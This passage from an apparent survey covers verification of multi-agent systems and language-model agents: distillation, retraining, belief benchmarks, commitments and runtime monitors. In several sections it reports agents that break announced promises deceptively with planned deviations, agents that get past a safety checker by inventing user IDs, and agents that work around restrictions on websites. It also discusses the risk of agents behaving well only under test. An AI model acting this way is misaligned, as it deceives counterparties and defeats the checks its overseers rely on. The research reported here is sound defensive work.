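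These networks are tiny, and the proofs hold for simplified physics in which short linear pieces replace the trigonometric functions. Only Simple Spread has several agents, and they observe one another's positions but don't exchange messages.

The formulas cannot contain knowledge or commitment operators. Their basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the tilt is below 0.1". A commitment *record* could be added as extra variables in the environment. Knowledge is harder to express, because K_m φ compares the actual run with other runs that look the same to the merchant, while an LTL formula describes one run at a time.

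A temporal proof is enough to establish one important knowledge requirement. Suppose the merchant's local state determines whether it delivers, and a verifier has proved that it never delivers unless the customer has paid. By Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle, it then never delivers without *knowing* of the payment. For other knowledge requirements, a verifier could encode two copies of the system and have the solver look for two runs that appear the same to the merchant, one where it is supposed to know φ and one where φ is false. This would roughly double the number of variables in a search that is already slow.

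### Replacing the network with a decision tree

If a network is too hard to check directly, a verifier can train a simpler model to imitate it and check the simpler model instead. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this for simulated drones that had learned to communicate. Five drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. Each drone can send one of 128 message codes, whose meanings emerged during training.

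The method has four stages:

1. Describe each situation by features, such as the distance to the nearest target or the number of drones within range.
2. Train a decision tree for each drone to predict the network's action from these features. This step is called distillation.
3. Translate the trees into a model for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker.
4. Check the requirements, mostly on pairs of drones to avoid state explosion.

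Trees that used only the 14 raw numbers each drone observes chose the same action as the network in 78.2% of cases. Adding spatial features raised this to 89.4%, communication features to 94.7%, and task features to 97.9%. Each tree had about 1,800 decision points. Agreement also depended on the form of the messages. It was only about 85% for two other sets of drones, which exchanged continuous values instead of codes, and checking took around three hours instead of 52 minutes.

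Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties, and the tree model met 16, including all five safety properties. They also ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes. The table gives the probability of each event in an episode.

| Event | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| All drones keep the minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
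| The drones capture at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The drones capture all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| The drones make a coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

One of the cooperation properties is that the team becomes "aware" of a target after a drone finds it. "Aware" here means only that another drone sends a particular message code within ten steps, which is not knowledge in the sense of K_i.

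The tree and the network choose different actions about 2% of the time, so a proof about the tree does not prove the same property of the network. A single different action can put a drone on a path that the tree would never have taken. If the tree and the network start from the same point, their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the probability of a collision can differ by at most the probability of any disagreement. That is at most the number of steps times the disagreement rate. Farooq and Iqbal calculate 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1. Their calculation also counts only one decision per step, and with five drones deciding at each step, the figure is 21.

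The tree model's collision probability is 0.7 percentage points below the limit. For this argument to extend the result to the networks, the trees must disagree with them in at most seven decisions per million, but the measured disagreement rate is about 21,000 per million.

A different kind of tree could avoid the problem. For each leaf, a network verifier would work out every action the network might take in the situations covered by that leaf, and the model would allow all of them. This abstraction might add runs but would not remove any, so a safety proof for the model would also hold for the network. However, if some leaves allow many actions, a safe network could appear unsafe.

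Another source of error in the PRISM model is that each pairwise check represents the remaining drones by statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that this could add as much as 0.08 percentage points of error per pair, or 1.68 points over the 21 pairs in a team of seven. Adding 1.68 points to their estimate of 0.41% gives 2.09%, although they conclude that the total would still be well below 1%. They suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with ranges, which they expect would raise the bound for five drones to about 0.8%. The ranges would hold with high statistical confidence but not with certainty.

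The simulation is therefore the best evidence that the networks rarely collide, and it doesn't need the trees. The trees are still useful for finding out why a requirement fails and for checking new requirements or starting positions.

### Learning the event model from observation

A verifier can try to learn an event model by watching what happens when agents act, instead of studying the network. In *Learning to Act* (2017), which extends their *Learning Action Models* (2015), Bolander and Gierasimczuk determine when this is possible. Their learner sees a stream of pairs, each giving all the facts before and after one execution of an action. The stream contains no errors and eventually includes every transition that the action can produce.

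They distinguish two standards of success. An action is *finitely identifiable* if the learner can at some point stop and announce the right model with certainty. It is *identifiable in the limit* if the learner eventually settles on the right model but may never know that it has.

- Deterministic actions that an agent can attempt in any state are finitely identifiable. Once the learner has seen the result from every starting state, nothing remains to find out.
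- Actions that can have several results from the same state are in general identifiable only in the limit.

Finite identification can take a long time, since n facts give 2^n starting states. It is much faster if the action is also unconditional, meaning that it always makes a given fact true, always makes it false or never changes it. Two observations are then enough if every fact starts with opposite values in the two. For example, if *paid* is true afterwards both times, the action always makes it true.

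Bolander and Gierasimczuk illustrate the second result with a fake coin that always lands tails. No number of tosses can rule out heads on a later toss. Likewise, even after 1,000 notices have arrived through the channel in the sale, the next one may get lost, so a verifier cannot delete the event "nothing arrives" from the model on this evidence. The verifier can still make a probabilistic claim. If each notice is independently lost with the same probability, 1,000 deliveries without a loss show with 95% confidence that this probability is below about 0.3%.

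For deterministic actions, the learner can start with an event model that contains every possible event and delete those that contradict an observation, much as a public announcement deletes worlds. This method would be wrong for the lossy channel, because the first successful delivery would delete the possibility of a loss.

These results assume that the learner sees every fact, but the customer cannot see whether a notice has arrived. Bolander and colleagues studied learners that see only some of the facts. In their first setting, the learner learns to predict what it will observe after each action, but it cannot always learn why. For example, someone who flips a switch, walks into the next room and finds a lamp on cannot rule out that a motion detector in the circuit turned the lamp on only when they entered.

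A learner can sometimes infer a hidden fact from a pattern in what it sees. Suppose repeating an action makes the visible fact q cycle through true, true, false. If the action is deterministic, the two states where q is true must differ, because they lead to different results. If the only other fact is p, the learner can conclude that the action sometimes changes p, without ever seeing p. A trained merchant with memory poses the same problem. It can respond differently to identical messages, so an observer who cannot see its memory may think it is a random process.

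Both studies have only one agent. Their algorithms can learn when an event is possible and what it changes, but not which events other agents can tell apart. As the sleeping child example showed, this is usually the hardest part of an event model to get right. For now the modeller has to supply this information, for instance from records of which messages each agent receives.

### What retraining does to a proof

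A proof about a network applies to one set of weights, so it does not cover the network after retraining, even if the weights have barely changed. The verifier can start again, reuse parts of the old proof or restrict the retraining in advance.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the structure of the old proof when a network is updated. Its program, IVAN, works with verifiers that split a problem into cases, such as whether the input to a particular ReLU is positive or negative, and keep splitting until the bounds in every case are good enough. In a small example, the original proof needed four splits and nine bound calculations. For an updated network with the same architecture, IVAN started from the five final cases and recalculated only their bounds. Removing splits that had not helped reduced this to three calculations. The result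 is as reliable as a new proof, because IVAN calculates every bound for the new weights. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, and at most 43 times as fast. The proofs cover single decisions, not behaviour over time.

Other methods reuse work when the requirement changes but the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out and gives conditions under which they remain ruled out for a related question. Another approach saves *templates*, which are ranges of values at a middle layer that the verifier has proved lead to an acceptable output. If the values for a new question fall inside a saved range, the verifier can stop at that layer.

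Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the share of questions that fit a template varies widely with the network and its training, and that in some cases templates are very unlikely to save any time. Their program, which decides whether to use templates and where to place them, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method. A template depends only on the layers after it, so it would remain valid if retraining changed only earlier layers, but fine-tuning often changes the last layers.

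Restricting how a network is retrained avoids the need for a new proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight such that every network within these ranges meets a given requirement. If training moves a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value, so the guarantee holds regardless of the new training data. In the experiments, the requirement is a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task, so a network that meets it can still get individual cases wrong. The bounds used to calculate the ranges also become looser in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers almost frozen and limit what the network can learn.

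*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to policies. The designer marks each action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The program then finds ranges of weights within which the policy never chooses a marked action in the original task. In two small grid worlds, policies retrained within these ranges stayed safe in the original task, whereas policies retrained with ordinary methods for reducing forgetting could lose their safe behaviour. The guarantee does not cover the new task, and the permitted ranges may not contain a policy that does well in it.

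In the sale, a designer could mark delivery as unsafe when no notice has arrived. A merchant that never delivers would pass this check, so the designer should also treat a violated commitment as an unsafe state. Waiting on the last day is then also marked as unsafe if a notice has arrived and the goods are in stock. Waiting can be marked this way only because the commitment has a deadline.

Retraining one agent can also change what another agent knows. Suppose the merchant delivers only after receiving a notice. A customer who receives the goods can then conclude that the notice arrived, so K_c K_m *paid* is true. If the seller retrains the merchant and it begins to deliver to regular customers on trust, such a customer can no longer conclude this from the arrival of the goods. The customer has lost knowledge even though its own program and observations have not changed. The seller could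 preserve that knowledge by allowing only weights for which the merchant never delivers without a notice.

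## Language-model agents: tracking knowledge and keeping promises

Suppose the seller replaces the merchant's small network with a language model, a network that writes text and, when set up as an agent, can also use tools such as e-mail and a payment system. The proofs in the previous section covered networks with a few dozen units, whereas a language model has billions of weights. Earlier merchants also sent offers in a fixed format, but this one may write "We should be able to get that to you next week." Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that free text between agents brings back the misunderstandings that formal agent languages were meant to prevent. A verifier can still test how well such an agent tracks knowledge and keeps promises, and can check its messages as it runs.

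### Nested beliefs

Researchers usually test this kind of reasoning with stories in which someone moves an object while others are out of the room. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is about a second-order belief, which is nested to the same depth as K_c K_m *paid*.

The number of nested beliefs can overstate how hard a question is. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch together as the cake is moved for the last time, then Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is where it actually is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore identifies the latest event that settles what Amy believes, the latest that settles what Amy thinks Ben believes, and so on down the chain. The number of different events is the question's effective order. In the earlier Hi-ToM benchmark, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order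 of four.

Their own benchmark, HopToM, has 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event. They tested four recent models on these questions and required direct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
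| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The models scored higher when they could reason at length before answering, averaging 60.5% on fourth-order questions, compared with 20.0% in the table. Human participants, who could not reread the stories, answered a third of the questions correctly.

The sale rarely needs more than second-order knowledge, but the direct answers were unreliable even at that level. Tests on two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, suggest a reason, since many of their wrong answers were correct answers to a shallower question. In the sale, this mistake would mean assuming that because the customer knows about the payment, the customer also thinks the merchant knows.

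### Altered puzzles and silent coordination

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, retold the muddy children puzzle with new stories, such as one about gymnasts who know which of the others have reached a final. They also changed who sees whom, so that each agent sees only a random selection of the others.

In the usual version of the muddy children puzzle, every child sees all the others. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children know that they are muddy in round k − q + 1, and the clean ones know that they are clean a round later. A language model that recognises the puzzle can apply this formula without working out what anyone knows. When children see only some of the others, there is no such formula, and the model has to eliminate possible worlds. The scores below are F1 scores, which reach 1 when every answer is right.

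| Model | Full view, classic story | Full view, new story | Partial view, classic story | Partial view, new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Changing the story made little difference when every agent could see all the others, but every score fell sharply when agents could see only some of the others. The puzzles are small for a program, since with ten agents, at least eight of whom have the property in question, there are only 56 possible worlds.

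All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The prompt also asks for the answer before the explanation, which handicaps any model that doesn't reason before it writes. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 46%, about chance, on the ordinary muddy children puzzle.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can use such knowledge to coordinate. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same list of four words, and win if they choose the same word without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. The best choice is a Schelling point, an option that each player picks because they expect the other to pick it. It depends on who knows what:

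- If both players know each other's profession, they should choose the word that suits both.
- If only the first player knows the other's profession, they should choose the second player's word.
- If neither knows, they should choose the unrelated word.

Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated nearly every time in the first two cases. Most of the other 13 models coordinated only 20–30% of the time in the second. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. A common error was treating private knowledge as if both players shared it. But most of the other models were small open ones, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of large models from other companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged the models' reasoning.

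### Using the logic to check a model's reasoning

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, used dynamic epistemic logic to train a verifier that scores each step of a model's reasoning about beliefs:

1. A script generates 20,000 stories with questions in the style of Hi-ToM.
2. A simulator treats each sentence as an event, applies product update and computes the correct belief after every sentence.
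3. GPT-4o-mini answers the questions step by step, and the simulator's results determine which steps are right.
4. A model with eight billion weights learns to predict whether a step is right.

To answer a new question, a small language model writes up to 1,024 chains of reasoning. The verifier scores the steps in each chain, and the final answer is the one whose chains have the highest total score.

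On Hi-ToM questions, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 47.4% to 81.0% and that of Qwen3-4B from 75.1% to 84.5%. Choosing the most common answer instead did not help, so the gain came from the verifier and not just from the extra attempts. The gains were mostly smaller on stories that a psychologist wrote by hand, where Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 84.8% to 88.8%. Wu and colleagues used the best of four ways of combining the step scores, so the reported gains may be larger than a user would see.

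High scores on Hi-ToM's deeper questions are weak evidence of deep reasoning, since few of those questions need it. The benchmark's conventions also differ from dynamic epistemic logic. In the prompt's worked example, Liam tells everyone that the celery is in the bathtub, and under the prompt's rules a speaker expects listeners to believe a claim. Owen hears this, so by product update Owen should now think that Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is in the bathtub. The example leaves this third-order belief unchanged, on the grounds that public speech affects only first- and second-order beliefs.

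The verifier is a trained network, so a high score is evidence that the reasoning is right but does not prove it. HopTrace, a method from the HopToM study, leaves the reasoning to an ordinary program. The language model reads the story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. The program then answers any question from these records. HopTrace averaged 76.6% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the best methods in which the models did the reasoning. On a subset of 90 questions, replacing the models' records with correct ones raised accuracy from 73.1% to 100%, so all the errors on that subset came from recording who observed what. Baltag and colleagues had trouble with the same step in the case of the three children.

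### From a sentence to a commitment

Suppose the merchant writes, "We'll try to have the lamp with you by Friday once the payment clears." To enter this in a commitment record, a program has to make several decisions:

- Is it a promise? "We'll try" could be a promise to deliver, a promise to make an effort or only a prediction.
- Who is the debtor? "We" could mean the seller or the marketplace that runs the agent.
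- What is the antecedent? A payment may clear two days after the customer makes it, so *cleared* is not the same as *paid*.
- What is the consequent? "With you" means delivered, not dispatched, and "Friday" needs a date and a time.
- Which conditions are implied? The merchant presumably doesn't promise to deliver to a wrong address.

One reasonable result is C(m, c, *cleared*, *delivered by Friday 18:00*). But C(m, c, *paid*, *dispatched by Friday 18:00*) is also well formed, and a model checker will accept either.

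Measurements from related tasks suggest that such errors are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that GPT-4o produced valid syntax for 96.1% of a set of planning problems, but only 24.8% of its versions had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. For translation into temporal logic, accuracy ranged from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the tool handled ambiguity. These results come from older models and do not involve commitments, so they are only a rough guide.

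A designer can avoid much of the problem by having the agent fill in a form with the debtor, creditor, conditions and deadlines, and by agreeing with the customer that only the form, not the accompanying text, is binding. The customer should see the form before paying.

Even a perfectly translated promise may be one that the agent has no means to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines such promises. For example, a shop's assistant might promise to write when the lamp is back in stock, although it has no e-mail tool and will not remember the conversation. A program can catch many of these promises by comparing the consequent with the agent's list of tools. This comparison is a simple version of the safety test by Marengo and colleagues, which checks whether a debtor has enough control to discharge its commitment.

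### Who can release the agent from a promise

In a group chat, people other than the creditor may tell the agent to forget its promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with scripted office conversations in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* In a typical script, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, the assistant agrees, and somebody then cancels the request. The paper follows Singh in allowing only Alice, somebody she has named, or somebody the operator's policy authorises to release the assistant. Seniority alone does not give a manager this power.

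An agent can fail by carrying out a promise after a valid release, or by dropping one when the person cancelling it had no right to do so. Wei and colleagues measured both errors because an agent that never drops a promise avoids the second but always makes the first. The accuracy columns compare runs with and without a paragraph in the agent's instructions explaining who may cancel. All figures are percentages, and both error rates come from runs without that paragraph.

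| Model | Carried out a released promise | Dropped a promise without a valid release | Accuracy without policy | Accuracy with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 18 | 32 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 19 | 36 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 61 | 25 | 35 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 | 58 | 29 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 64 | 35 | 63 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 | 28 | 50 | 81 |

Some of the dropped promises were forgotten. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 64% of its promises even when nobody had cancelled them. The stronger models, however, dropped promises when the wrong people directly ordered them to. Without the policy, gpt-6.1-sol dropped its promise in 83% of runs where a colleague told it to and in every run where a manager did. With the policy, it usually asked Alice first.

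Smaller models had a different problem. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge Alice's cancellation and then book the room a few turns later, when somebody announced that the agenda was final. Telling it the policy on who may cancel barely helped, because it had lost track of whether the promise was still open. Having the agent keep its own commitment record stopped this error in four of the five models tested with it. Adding the record to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's accuracy from 49% to 83%.

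### Promises to other agents

The agents in the office chat had nothing to gain by breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models in six simple games in which each player announces a move and can then privately choose another. The models chose a different move from the one they had announced in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models did so without mentioning that they were breaking a promise.

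The researchers searched every combination of announcements for opportunities to deviate, so their result does not estimate how often agents would cheat customers. Some deviations benefited the other players, and an announced move is a weaker promise than an offer that a customer has paid for.

In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played ten rounds and wrote a private plan before each announcement. When a model deviated from its announcement, its plan usually already included the deviation. This was true in over 90% of cases in the conditions with the most deception. The same model could be completely honest in one game and deceptive nearly every time in another, so honesty in one setting is weak evidence of honesty in the next.

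The models also differed in whether they treated an announcement as binding. The resulting differences in winnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A protocol that defines messages by commitments, as Singh proposed, would give both sides the same standard for interpreting them.

### Checking negotiations as they happen

Two widely used standards now connect language-model agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, links an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, carries messages between agents. Neither one checks whether a negotiation is fair or efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, add a program that inspects each A2A message before delivering it. Its rules, or invariants, include these:

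- Each offer has the next turn number.
- Nobody can change the deadline.
- The shares that the two sides demand of any item add up to no more than the whole.
- No bidder sees another's bid before an auction closes.
- A bid revealed at the end matches a coded version that the bidder sent earlier.

The program returns any message that breaks a firm rule and forwards merely suspicious ones with a note. The rule about shares is a mistake if read literally. If each side asks for 60% of an item, the demands add up to 120%, so the program rejects the second offer, even though bargaining exists to settle such disagreements.

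In 30 negotiations per condition, two Llama models always reached agreement when they used the structured messages, with or without the checks. The checks made the results more consistent, but the average outcome improved slightly for one model and worsened slightly for the other. Albayaydh and Zhao planned to measure how often the program stepped in but report no figure, so their results do not show how often agents broke the rules.

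In their auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. One model's winning bid equaled its true value in all 30 auctions, while the other's did in only one. The item went to the right bidder every time, and both models' bids were valid messages. A message checker cannot detect the difference because a bidder's true value is private, just as a customer cannot check a merchant's beliefs.

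Unlike model checking, this program and the monitor for the sale cannot verify claims about runs that have not happened, such as that every negotiation will end. The program also misses manipulation in the text of a valid message. Its advantage is that the operator can replace one language model with another and keep the same checks.

### Verifying several agents together

Only two of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed verify systems of several agents, and both do so by merging the system into a single automaton. Neither covers what a group of agents could achieve against the others. If agents remember everything they have seen but cannot see one another's internal states, as is usual for language models, no algorithm can determine this in general. Verified plans are also short, typically 5 to 30 actions.

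Runtime checks are more developed, but blocking bad actions is not enough to make a task succeed. In one study of customer-service tasks, a checker blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions by agents built on two open models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing user IDs. A merchant that must not deliver without a notice could similarly invent a notice number, so the checker should look up the number in the message log.

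Steering an agent towards a permitted action seems to work better. Agent-C applies the rules while the model is writing a request to a tool. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Both results come from single studies, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest certainty rating.

### Actions outside the model

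A proof covers only the actions in the formal model, which is known as the closed-world problem. The merchant we described for MCMAS could only make an offer, deliver, refuse or do nothing. A language-model merchant with a web browser could also change the delivery address on the carrier's website or edit the commitment record. The proof does not rule out these actions, because the formal model does not include them. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

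One response is to restrict the agent to actions that the model covers. The operator removes the browser and lets the agent act only through an adapter such as Kiko, which offers it a fixed set of messages. The proof then depends on the agent having no other way to act.

Another approach is to make the formal model fit the agent by adding an action called "anything else", which can change every part of the system that the agent can reach. Most guarantees about the merchant then fail, but some still hold. Suppose the bank holds the customer's money until the carrier confirms delivery, and the merchant cannot influence either. Then the merchant never receives the money without delivering the goods, whatever the language model does. It is often easier to prove something about the bank and the carrier than about the merchant.

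### Behaviour in tests and in use

When nobody can prove how an agent will behave, the operator has to rely on tests. An agent's actions depend on its local state, which for a language model includes all the text in its context. A test is therefore a good guide only if it puts the agent in local states similar to those it will have in use. Invented names, an unusually tidy website or a scripted conversation can make the test states different. An agent that can tell it is being tested could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

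Tests can mislead even if the agent never notices it is being tested. Dantas and colleagues point out that most studies use fixed or isolated tasks, whereas real tasks are open-ended, and that a model may have seen the test questions in training. The operator may also update the model after testing. In the auction experiment, switching from one Llama model to the other would have changed how truthfully the agent bid, but nobody could have detected this from who won.

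### When AI writes the specification and the proof

Language models are also making verification easier. A tool called DafnyPro helps them write proofs for programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It succeeded on 86% of a standard set of problems, 16 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The verifier rejects any proof that doesn't work, so users do not have to trust the language model.

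The formula may still be wrong. For example, a language model might write the earlier AG(*delivered* → *paid*) for "the merchant delivers when the customer has paid". It helps to have the language model describe a few runs that satisfy the formula and a few that violate it, and ask the seller whether each is acceptable. A model checker should confirm that each run satisfies or violates the formula as described.

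A language model can also write the description of the merchant that the model checker needs, but that description is only a hypothesis about how the merchant behaves. Logs of past sales can refute the hypothesis but not confirm it. Making proofs easier to produce lets the seller prove more about the description without learning more about the agent.

The gap is smaller if the language model writes a program and the program takes the actions. VeriGuard, a system from Google, has a language model write a policy as code, proves that the code meets its requirements, and uses the code to check the agent's actions as it runs. A seller could have a language model write the rule for when to deliver, prove that the rule never allows delivery without a notice, and give only this program access to the warehouse. The proof would then cover the code that decides on deliveries. The language model would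 still write to customers, so the seller would still need a commitment record and a monitor for the promises the model makes to them.
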